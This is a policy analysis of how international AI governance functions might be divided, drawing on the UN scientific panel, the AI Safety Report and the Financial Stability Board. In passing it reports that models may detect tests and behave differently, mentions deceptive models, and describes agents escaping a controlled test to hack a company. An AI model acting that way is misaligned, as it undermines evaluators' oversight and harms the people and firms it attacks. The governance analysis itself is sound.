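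### Five functions, pair by pair

The tests are easier to judge when applied to particular functions. Safety research, scientific assessment (building consensus on risks), standard setting, verification and emergency response form ten possible pairs. For each pair, the table gives the strongest consideration for and against putting both functions in the same body. The results are judgements, and someone who weighed the tests differently could reach different conclusions about several pairs.

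| Pair | For joining | For separating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and assessment | Same experts | Assessors would judge their own work | Disputed |
| Research and standards | Researchers invent the tests that standards require | Negotiators could steer research towards convenient answers | Separate |
| Research and verification | Both need deep access to models | Companies may shut out researchers who could report violations | Separate |
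| Research and emergency response | Researchers can diagnose a failing model | Projects last years, emergencies hours | Separate, with researchers on call |
| Assessment and standards | Rules need evidence | States could dispute the science to avoid the rule | Separate |
| Assessment and verification | Inspections produce useful data | One publishes, the other keeps secrets | Separate |
| Assessment and emergency response | Past incidents are evidence | Very different speeds | Separate |
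| Standards and verification | Inspectors learn which rules they can check | The rule-writer may hide that its rule is failing | Disputed |
| Standards and emergency response | Incidents reveal gaps in the rules | A slow negotiation could delay a warning | Separate |
| Verification and emergency response | Both handle secret technical information | Companies may not report accidents to an inspector | Separate |

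The last pair has a precedent in American aviation. Pilots had been reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which runs the reporting system for the FAA.

Emergency response therefore gets its own body. Research and assessment are kept separate from standards and verification, but whether to merge the two functions within each pair is disputed. Merging both pairs gives three bodies in total, and merging neither gives five. The plan by Ho and colleagues separates the two pairs in the same way.

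The case for combining research and assessment in one body is stronger for AI than for climate. Ho and colleagues cite a recent climate assessment that drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but they find relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. An assessor with little to summarize may have to commission studies or run some itself. But if its own researchers conclude that a model is dangerous, their colleagues are poorly placed to review that conclusion. An assessment also needs broad participation to be believed, while research can start with a few countries and laboratories. The assessor could avoid most of the conflict of interest by commissioning research without running a laboratory.

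A designer could also join the two now and split them once the field has matured, but the temporary merger might last for decades. Koremenos and colleagues observe that institutions rarely adapt quickly. Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45.

Whether one body should both set standards and verify compliance may depend on the standard. If it only sets a reporting format, one small office can write it and check that countries use it. If it delays a valuable model, both the company and its government have reason to hide a violation, and other states will want evidence from inspectors whose reputation doesn't depend on the standard's success. But without daily contact with inspectors, standard-setters might demand a measurement that no inspector can make and learn of the problem only a year later.

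Some existing institutions leave enforcement to individual countries. Koremenos and colleagues describe how WTO panels judge trade disputes but leave retaliation to the injured country. Under the anti-bribery convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), national courts enforce the rules against companies, while international inspections check that governments police bribery by their companies. An AI regime could similarly leave most company inspections to national authorities and inspect those authorities. This would need fewer international inspectors but would work poorly where a government wants to protect its leading company.

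### Can anyone separate the functions of a general-purpose technology?

The functions are distinct in the table, but with AI they often overlap. If a team tests whether a model can break into a simulated power station, the test is research for the team, evidence for the assessors and a compliance check for the inspectors. During an attack, emergency staff might run it again to learn what they are facing. The subject matter is also hard to delimit, since the same model can plan hospital shifts and search software for flaws. Ho and colleagues point out that billions of people use AI every day and that the frontier models of a year ago are already outdated and widely available.

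Governance functions that rely on the same tools don't have to belong to the same body. A hospital laboratory can run the same blood test for a doctor, a researcher and a court, each of whom uses the result to make a different decision. Separate AI governance bodies could likewise share test results, as long as it is clear which may issue a warning and which may declare a violation. Which AI systems they should cover is a separate question.

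Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* that current efforts are weak because they are too broad, and that states should coordinate only where one country's system clashes with another's. Binding rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on shared test methods and reporting formats, and would decide everything else themselves. For example, the binding rules could cover a model that can attack foreign power stations, but each country would make its own rules for hospital scheduling software.

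Stauffacher compares this to bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on extra standards for banks whose collapse would endanger the global system and left most other banking rules national. He would similarly apply extra international standards only to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ basic calculations that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for presumed systemic risk at 10²⁵, so his rules would cover fewer models.

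A narrow scope makes a division of functions more manageable, but the computing threshold that defines it would need repeated revision. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall outside the binding rules while remaining just as dangerous. Stauffacher therefore wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold regularly. This would combine assessment with part of standard setting, two functions that the table separates. Whoever moves the threshold decides which companies face binding rules, so governments would have a strong reason to influence which scientists are appointed to the panel. The panel could instead publish its estimate of what models near the threshold can do, and a body of governments could decide by a fixed deadline whether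 to move it.

Within this narrower scope, Stauffacher assigns negotiations to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and technical cooperation to existing standards bodies and safety institutes, but he names no body to inspect compliance with the binding rules.

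## A separate body for scientific assessment

How far governments can rely on a scientific assessment of AI depends on who picks the experts, what evidence they can get, who checks their drafts, who approves the final wording and whether anyone has to respond.

### Approval line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the best-known model. Governments and observer organizations nominate its authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among the nominees. The authors summarize published research and do no new research for the report. They send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments, and they must answer every comment. One recent volume drew more than 78,000 comments. A full round of reports takes roughly seven years.

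At the end, government delegates review a short summary for policymakers and must reach consensus on each line. Ho and colleagues explain that any change must be consistent with the longer scientific report behind the summary. Delegates can therefore delete or soften a finding, but they cannot invent one. When they reviewed one summary in 2014, they removed charts that sorted countries' emissions by income. The analysis stayed in the full report, which is more than a thousand pages long.

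In return, governments find it harder to dismiss text they have approved, though they sometimes try. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report.

The alternative is for experts to publish what they themselves agree on. This is quicker and can be blunter, though governments have less of a stake in the result. It also seems to suit AI better for now. Ho and colleagues point out that AI has no discipline as robust as climate science to counter political interests. If the full report relied on two ambiguous studies of whether models help beginners make a pathogen, delegates could, without contradicting either study, weaken the summary until it was useless.

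### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lets the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publish independently but gives governments control over appointments. The General Assembly adopted the resolution, which created both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, without a vote in August 2025 after months of negotiation.

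The Secretary-General holds an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. Governments may nominate candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, but a conflict does not automatically disqualify them, so a researcher at an AI company could join if she declared her employer.

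The 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States and China lead in frontier AI but have only two members each, together a tenth of the seats. Ho and colleagues warned that broad representation might make it harder to overcome the scientific difficulties and reach a meaningful consensus. That problem is smaller than the panel's list of nationalities suggests, since Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, has taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped write the plan by Ho and colleagues, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

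The panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government, and no government approves their text. Governments still have some influence through the panel's funding and mandate. The resolution provides no new money, so the panel relies partly on voluntary contributions, which donors must disclose. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the first report. The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the mandate during a review in its session beginning in September 2027.

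The panel's mandate excludes military AI. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* traces the explicit exclusion to a June 2025 draft. This boundary is awkward because AI is a general-purpose technology. For example, the panel can examine whether a model would help a criminal gang break into a power station's software, but not whether it would help an army do the same.

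### The report of July 2026

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, after the panel first met in March. It describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Members decided what to include, and the text represents their "broad consensus", so no member has to endorse every point. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards, so the first report had much less outside checking than a climate assessment gets.

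The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to its web page, is that current safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the best models now answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. Measuring what models can do has also become harder, because they may have memorized the answers to public tests, they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, and they may recognize when they are being tested and behave differently.

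The panel also found that AI development is highly concentrated. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. AI systems also perform unevenly. In Tigrinya, a language spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Governments and companies already use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but rarely measure whether they work.

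The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. Secretary-General Guterres was only partly right when he told governments at the launch, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The panel lists several subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. On jobs, it cites a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but near-zero effects in Danish data.

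### What the Geneva meeting did with it

The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI but make no rules. UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill called it a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, and officials said it would complement existing initiatives rather than centralize them.

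The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, five days after the report came out. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the panel one hour to present, followed by two hours of high-level government speeches. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries.

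The written outcome was a summary by the meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador. CADE lists among its recurring themes the gap between countries in AI, the need for skills and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. Several of these match chapters of the panel's report. But these themes don't bind anyone, and no government had to accept, reject or answer any particular finding in the report.

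Governments may also have been more interested in some chapters than others. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that organizers received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A country without AI engineers or reliable electricity has good reason to put capacity-building first. But the panel's warnings about testing and deceptive models therefore reached an audience that was, on the whole, more interested in capacity-building than in safety.

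The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should involve more work for governments. Its co-chairs must hold consultations in which states try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This obligation is still far weaker than the one in the Montreal Protocol on ozone, whose members must reassess their controls at least every four years in light of expert findings.

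### A second report on overlapping ground

Another international assessment, the International AI Safety Report, already existed when the UN panel began work. Britain commissioned it after hosting the first AI summit in 2023, and Bengio also chairs it. The British science ministry (DSIT) published the first, interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in 2024. The latest edition appeared in February 2026.

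| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel's report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts from many countries | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Final say over the text | The chair, after advice from experts whom governments nominate | The panel, by broad consensus |
| Publication | May 2024, January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates in late 2025 | July 2026, then every year |
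| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Evidence | Existing research, with no right to test models | Existing research, with no right to test models |
| Formal audience | Governments in the AI summit process | All UN members, through the Global Dialogue |

Both can produce a full report within about a year, and their formal access to models is similar. A British government institute that tests frontier models hosts the Safety Report's secretariat, so the secretariat's staff can easily consult people who know the models well. But they cannot publish what a company has shown the testers in confidence.

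On balance the reports complement each other, with some duplication on frontier risks. They overlap most on what frontier models can do and how they might cause harm, but the UN panel relied on the earlier work for these subjects instead of repeating it. The panel cites the February edition for the evidence dilemma and for the complaint that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It adds subjects such as languages, farming and children's rights, and takes the results to countries that are not represented at the AI summits.

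But their agreement does not amount to two independent confirmations, because one man leads or co-leads both reports and one cites the other. An error in the February edition could easily reappear in July. Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safe AI, calls in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* for the Dialogue to connect these efforts with others, including a forthcoming safety report from the Global South. A sensible arrangement would leave the detailed work on frontier risks to the Safety Report and have UN panel members who did not write it check its main conclusions.

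### Independence and access to evidence

Governments have more reason to interfere with a scientific finding when it can trigger a costly rule, as with the computing threshold that Stauffacher wants scientists to review. Climate delegates argue for days even over a summary that isn't binding. Ho and colleagues therefore want a clear buffer between experts and policymakers.

Separating the scientific panel from policymaking shields it from political pressure partly because the panel has so little power. If states were legally required to act on its findings, some of that pressure would return, even if the panel remained a separate body. Designers therefore have to accept some trade-off between protecting the assessment from government interference and ensuring that governments respond to it.

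Lack of access to evidence is a bigger problem for AI than for climate. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but only a company and the people it gives access can examine the inside of its unreleased model. According to the United Nations report, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and outsiders depend to a large extent on the companies' goodwill. Some methods for detecting dishonesty in a model require access to its internal workings, which developers of closed models rarely grant.

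Companies can bias an assessment by choosing which results to publish, even if every published result is true. Suppose company A finds that its model helps beginners with 2 of 10 steps in making a toxin, and publishes the result. Company B's model helps with 5 of the 10, and company B publishes nothing. A panel that summarizes published research can report a concern only about A, even though A's model is the safer of the two. This gives A a reason not to publish its results the next year.

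The panel could reduce this problem without new powers by asking every company the same questions and publishing a list of those that declined to answer. It could also get evidence from people who already have access. Finlay proposes linking the panel with the international network of government institutes that evaluate advanced AI. The institutes could pass on combined results, for instance that four of the six models tested could do a certain task. But there are so few frontier companies that outsiders might guess which four models those were.

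If the scientists had inspection powers, they would get better evidence, but also secrets they could not publish. A separate verification body could instead collect the evidence and release as much as it can. Until states create one, the panel has to rely on companies and the institutes those companies cooperate with.

### Speed and disagreement

A common objection is that any assessment of AI will be out of date when it appears. The UN panel cites research finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The IPCC's seven-year cycle would be unusable for AI, because even the slower rate would multiply the length by about 4,000 over that period, if the trend lasted that long.

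The United Nations press release for the report calls the panel a body "designed to move with the technology", because it can issue short thematic briefs between annual reports. The subjects it has suggested include the environment, child safety and whether governance instruments work. These are worth covering, but a government would not learn from them what a model released last month can do. Ho and colleagues suggest that, given the pace of change, less formal advisory panels that can respond faster may be needed.

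However, much of what governments need to know changes slowly enough for an annual report to cover. For example, the finding that nobody independently tests frontier models to a common standard doesn't become outdated just because a new model is released. Urgent findings about a particular model should go to whoever handles emergencies, without waiting for 40 people to agree on the wording.

The other common objection is that experts disagree too much about AI to produce a consensus, most obviously about whether it could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that their Commission on Frontier AI start by organizing conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework, as the UN-backed biodiversity panel did, so that researchers at least use terms in the same way.

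An assessment can be useful even when its authors disagree. The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, and experts who differ about the future can still agree on how many models each country produced last year. In allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Bengio says he wants governments to understand the different scenarios for AI's development. They can do that without settling on one forecast.

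"Broad consensus" is less helpful here because it doesn't show how many members disagreed or about what. Suppose 30 members put the chance of some catastrophe within ten years below 1%, and the other 10 put it above 10%. A sentence that all 40 could accept might say only that the risk "remains uncertain". A minister deciding whether to pay for emergency planning would learn more from the two estimates and the number of members behind each.

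## Standard setting and the Financial Stability Board as a coordinating model

When scientists report that a model can help people attack power stations, somebody has to turn that finding into a rule developers can follow. Several organizations already write rules for AI, but few cover frontier models, and nobody coordinates the organizations' work. The closest precedent for a coordinating body is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has brought financial regulators and standard-setters together since 2009.

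### Who writes AI standards now

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. Experts, many of them from companies, write its draft standards, and national standards bodies vote on them. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023 and covers how an organization should manage AI, including who is responsible for it, how to assess risks and what records to keep. Private auditors can certify that a company follows it.

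Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model with advanced abilities in coding and cybersecurity, but withheld it from the public because of the risks (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). ISO/IEC 42001 has no rule on when to withhold a model, so Anthropic had to decide by its own criteria. Another certified company could have released a similar model and kept its certificate.

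The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, writes technical standards for communications networks and the AI that runs inside them. It also works with ISO and the IEC on ways to show whether a picture or recording came from an AI system. The OECD's 38 members, mostly rich countries, adopted a broader set of AI principles in 2019, and EU lawmakers drew on the OECD's definition of an AI system for the AI Act. Since 2025 the OECD has also collected developers' reports on how they follow a voluntary G7 code.

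Government testing institutes have their own network. Its ten founding members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

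The network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare what goes wrong, but the network doesn't issue formal standards. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, members were more interested in the testing methods than in the models' scores. This is useful groundwork for standards, because a limit on what a model may do means little if two laboratories measure it differently.

These bodies overlap most on risk management. A developer could follow ISO/IEC guidance on AI risks, answer the OECD's questions about the same risks and then discuss them with a national institute that wants to test its model. The repetition wastes some time but does little harm unless the requests conflict. Since 2001, ISO, the IEC and the ITU have had a joint forum for avoiding such conflicts, but the OECD and the institutes' network do not belong to it.

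The gaps are more serious. None of these bodies has set a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must withhold a model. None can require a government to adopt its standards, and none regularly checks which governments have done so. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found early standards from ISO and the IEC but little implementation support, oversight or certification. Companies can now get certificates, but only for how they manage AI.

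### A standard-setter for frontier AI

Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would fill these gaps by writing safety standards for advanced models. They expect that regulators with few AI experts could adopt these standards instead of writing their own, and that governments that ignored a widely accepted standard would face some pressure to explain why. They also expect national rules to become more consistent. This could help countries that buy AI, because developers who fear that customers will misuse a model or steal its design may refuse to sell where rules are inconsistent or weak.

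The hardest problem is speed. An ISO standard typically takes about three years. The European Union asked its standards bodies to finish the main standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Ho and colleagues suggest that the organization work with faster expert bodies and use expedited procedures. For example, governments could agree once that developers must check whether a model can attack critical infrastructure, and a small technical group could then update the test every few months. Governments would have to decide how much power to give this group, because making the test's tasks harder can let through a model that would have been stopped for completing easier ones.

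A body with fewer members would also act faster. Ho and colleagues think a few frontier states, or like-minded states with the right expertise, may have to deal with urgent risks at first, but warn that other countries may be harder to enlist later.

Countries can adopt a standard without joining the body that wrote it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has about 40 members, but Ho and colleagues note that many other states follow its standards because they consider this in their interest. The FATF also publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks tend to be more cautious with customers there. An AI organization would need to give countries a comparable reason to comply. Ho and colleagues suggest access to computing power, since a few countries host most of the cloud and chip industries.

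The organization would also have to keep deciding which models its rules cover. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. A standard written for five companies might then have to cover several hundred, many without a safety team.

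### How the Financial Stability Board works

Unlike the Governance Organization, a hub leaves most of the writing of standards to others. The case for a hub in finance became clear in 2008. AIG, an American insurer, had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments. The banks appeared protected to their supervisors, while insurance supervisors oversaw AIG's insurance companies but not the unit that sold the protection. When AIG nearly collapsed that September, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had to offer it an $85 billion loan.

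The G7 created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, to discuss risks to the financial system, but the forum left out most large emerging economies. At their London summit in 2009, the G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate financial authorities (EFE, *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos soberanos*). The FSB took over the forum's work and brought in China, India, Brazil and others.

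The FSB has a charter but no treaty. Its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, according to the notice at the front of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Its members still commit to implementing international financial standards and undergoing peer reviews. They include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and the FSB consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups (FSB 2026). The largest economies have three seats each, usually for the finance ministry, the central bank and a market regulator. The FSB makes decisions by consensus.

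The FSB's members also include international standard-setters. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes rules for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) for securities markets, and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. The International Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules for companies in well over a hundred countries. These bodies report to the FSB on their work, but its charter protects their independence and each has its own governing body.

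The process usually begins when an FSB committee spots a weakness that no single supervisor can see in full. One current example is stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. EFE reports that they were worth about $300 billion in mid-2026, with 99% of that value tied to the dollar. An issuer doesn't know who holds its tokens or in which country holders will ask for their money back. If holders rushed to sell, the issuer might have to sell off the US government bonds it keeps in reserve, and the trouble could spread to the banking system.

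The FSB can then write broad recommendations itself or ask a standard-setter for detailed rules. When a standard is ready, the FSB endorses it and urges its members to adopt it. Officials from other member countries later review how fully members have adopted it, either in one country or on one subject across all members. The FSB reports the results to the G20, whose finance ministers and leaders can put pressure on countries that lag behind. Publicity is about the strongest penalty available. In 2011, for example, the FSB publicly named Libya and Venezuela for failing to cooperate with a check on whether countries share financial information.

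A standard-setter asked for a rule may not produce the desired result. In 2009 the G20 asked the International Accounting Standards Board and its American counterpart to agree on a single set of high-quality rules, including a way for banks to recognize bad loans earlier. Neither the G20 nor the FSB could order the two boards to agree, and they issued different rules on loan losses, the international board in 2014 and the American board in 2016. Both rules made banks recognize losses earlier, but a bank in New York and a bank in Paris still calculate the expected losses on an identical new loan differently.

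### The capital surcharge for the largest banks

The capital surcharge for systemically important banks is the most successful example of this process. At the Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders asked the FSB to propose ways to deal with financial institutions so large that governments felt forced to rescue them. In 2010 the FSB recommended that the most important ones should be able to absorb larger losses than their competitors. The Basel Committee published a formula for calculating the extra capital in November 2011. That same month, the FSB published its first list of the banks the surcharge would affect, which had 29 names.

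The formula scores each bank in five equally weighted categories: its size, its links to other institutions, its complexity, its cross-border business and how hard it would be to replace. A bank's score in a category is roughly its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the total in every category scores 300. A bank scoring between 230 and 329 faces a surcharge of 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

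If this bank has risk-weighted assets of $1 trillion, the ordinary international rules call for capital of 7%, or $70 billion, mostly from shareholders' money and retained profits. The surcharge adds $15 billion. If the bank's share then grows to 3.5% in every category, its score rises to 350 and its surcharge to 2%, so it would need another $5 billion even if its risk-weighted assets stayed the same. The surcharge gives a bank a reason to avoid becoming more dangerous to everyone else.

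National supervisors phased in the surcharge between 2016 and 2019. In June 2016 the Basel Committee reported that all five jurisdictions with banks on the list (China, the European Union, Japan, Switzerland and the United States) had compliant rules. The United States went beyond the minimum. The Federal Reserve estimated in 2015 that its own method would give JPMorgan Chase a surcharge of 4.5%, compared with 2.5% under the international formula.

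Adoption was as complete as could be hoped, but conditions were favourable. Only five jurisdictions had to act, most of them had recently spent public money to rescue banks, and each already had supervisors who could stop a bank from paying dividends if it ran short of capital.

The surcharge's effect is harder to judge. The FSB's 2021 evaluation found that capital ratios at the largest banks had doubled since 2011, but other new rules also contributed to the increase. In March 2023, customers withdrew money from Credit Suisse, a bank on the list, so quickly that it nearly collapsed, even though it met its capital requirements. The Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over.

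The slow pace would also be a problem for AI. The Basel Committee published its formula 26 months after the leaders' request, and the surcharge took full effect more than nine years after that request. At the growth rate the UN's scientific panel cites, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow 13- to 90-fold in those 26 months.

### Where recommendations stall

Most of the FSB's recommendations have been harder to implement than the surcharge. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) acknowledged that, despite active monitoring, members had not implemented the G20's reforms fully, consistently and on time. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, told the G20 that the FSB would shift its focus from writing policy to getting members to carry out what they had already agreed. A 2026 peer review, for example, found gaps in members' arrangements for lending temporary public money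 to a failing bank while the authorities wind it up or restructure it, as Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

An independent group led by former FSB chair Randal Quarles examined why FSB recommendations stall. It concluded in October 2026 that the main causes lie in individual countries, which differ in their laws, markets and political capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). But the group also found that the FSB had not always accounted for these differences when designing policies, which made some of them needlessly difficult or controversial. For emerging risks, it advised the FSB to start with broad principles and add detailed requirements only as it understands the risk better.

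This advice fits AI in one respect, since regulators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules for every danger. However, AI already has hundreds of frameworks that set out broad principles. A hub that followed the advice might only add to them unless it had a deadline for moving on to something more specific.

The need for consensus has also held the FSB back. In July 2025 it delivered a plan on the financial risks of climate change but paused further policy work as the United States retreated from the subject, according to a news report on 106.5 The Buzz. The United States did not need a formal veto, because a recommendation that the largest financial market would not follow would have had little value. An AI hub would depend at least as heavily on the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers.

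### What a Geotechnology Stability Board would coordinate

Bremmer and Suleyman propose their own version of the FSB, the Geotechnology Stability Board. With support from national regulators and international standard-setters, it would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises and to stop any crisis from spreading. It would also deal directly with the largest technology companies, because Bremmer and Suleyman think these companies matter to political stability in the way that the largest banks matter to financial stability. They hope this would make it harder for a company to escape regulation by choosing a convenient home country.

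The plan gives few procedural details, but the surcharge suggests how the work might proceed. The table applies the same steps to an AI model that can break into power station software.

| Step | Capital surcharge | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the weakness | G20 leaders and the FSB | National testing institutes, UN scientific panel |
| Assigning the work | FSB | Geotechnology Stability Board |
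| Writing the rule | Basel Committee | Test method: the institutes' network; company procedures: ISO/IEC; limit on release: no existing body |
| Applying it to companies | National bank supervisors | European Commission, some national and state regulators |
| Checking adoption | Basel Committee, FSB | Peer reviews that the board organizes |
| Reporting to leaders | FSB to the G20 | Board to the G20 or the UN |

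Such a board could be useful even without new powers. For example, it could notice that the institutes' network had developed a good test for attacks on power stations but that ISO/IEC had no standard requiring companies to run it. The board could then ask the ISO/IEC committee to start work on one. It could also publish a date by which it expected a draft.

The board could not solve the problem in the third row, however. When the FSB wanted a rule for large banks, it could turn to the Basel Committee, which had written capital rules since the 1980s. An AI hub that wanted a limit on releasing dangerous models would have no suitable body to ask. ISO and the IEC could write one in principle, but companies are heavily involved in the national standards bodies they work through, and how much danger to accept is largely a political question. The hub would therefore need a new standard-setter,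 such as the Governance Organization, so the two proposals would work better together than as alternatives.

The FSB is also a weaker model for crisis management than Bremmer and Suleyman's plan requires. It mostly works on preventing crises and has no money to lend. During the market turmoil of March 2020, the Federal Reserve supplied dollars to other central banks, while the FSB helped authorities share information and compare their responses. An AI board modeled on the FSB would be good at finding weaknesses in advance but would still need another body to handle the immediate response to an emergency, such as contacting power companies.

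### How far the comparison holds

Finance had the advantage of older institutions. The Basel Committee dates from 1974 and IOSCO from 1983, so the FSB inherited bodies with staff, procedures and members who knew one another. But this advantage was limited, because those same standard-setters had failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, and the Basel Committee had to rewrite much of its own work afterwards. The main change in 2009 was that heads of government wanted results. The ISO/IEC committee and the institutes' network are young, but they might mature quickly with similar support from heads of government.

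Legal power is a more important difference. The FSB can manage without binding authority because its members have it at home. Once a country has put a Basel standard into law, its supervisor can examine a bank's books, restrict its dividends and ultimately revoke its licence. In frontier AI, the European Commission has enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act, but the British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements. According to Seers of Reuters, Bailey wrote in August 2026 that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. In those countries, a ministry that received a hub's recommendation would have nobody to carry it out.

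The bargain between countries would be different too. Of the 29 banks on the first list, 17 were European, eight American, three Japanese and one Chinese. Most of the governments that negotiated the surcharge were therefore imposing a cost on their own banks in return for safer banks elsewhere. In frontier AI, American and Chinese companies would bear most of the cost of a strict standard. Most other governments could offer access to their markets in return, but they have no frontier developers to restrain.

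Regulators also know how to measure capital. Accountants and supervisors can argue about the value of a loan, but they can check a bank's reported capital ratio of 8.5% against its books. There is no comparable figure for how dangerous a model is, and a test result may depend on how long the testers try or which tools they give the model. For this reason, the institutes' network may be the most important of the existing bodies. Until its members can measure a capability reliably, companies could too easily dispute whether a model exceeds a numerical limit.

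The last difference is that AI has had no shared crisis. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident alarmed policymakers, but unlike the 2008 financial crisis, it didn't cost millions of people their jobs or savings. The years before 2009 suggest that agreement may be slow without such a crisis. The Financial Stability Forum, which included many of the Board's later members, met for a decade, but its members did not agree on a surcharge for large banks until after the collapse. Still, building a coordinating body for AI early has some value even if it achieves little at first. The G20 was able to expand the forum within months because the forum already had a secretariat and working groups.

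### The Board's own work on AI

The FSB has studied AI in finance since 2017, and on 10 June 2026 it moved from analysis to advice by publishing a draft set of 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial institutions that use AI. Four cover management of the whole firm, such as making its board responsible for overseeing AI. Six cover individual uses, from choosing a model and checking its data to human oversight, and two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. Under the draft, a large bank that uses AI for critical work should do more than a small insurer that uses it to summarize documents.

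The FSB described the practices as a menu, not an international standard, but supervisors may give them more weight than that. The law firm Skadden (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026) expects the practices to influence how supervisors judge banks, and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with them. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, was worried enough about this to ask in its July response that nobody turn the practices or their case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026). The group also pointed to an AI toolkit for supervisors that IOSCO had published in May. The FSB, as the hub, and IOSCO, as a specialized standard-setter, are therefore both already working on AI in finance.

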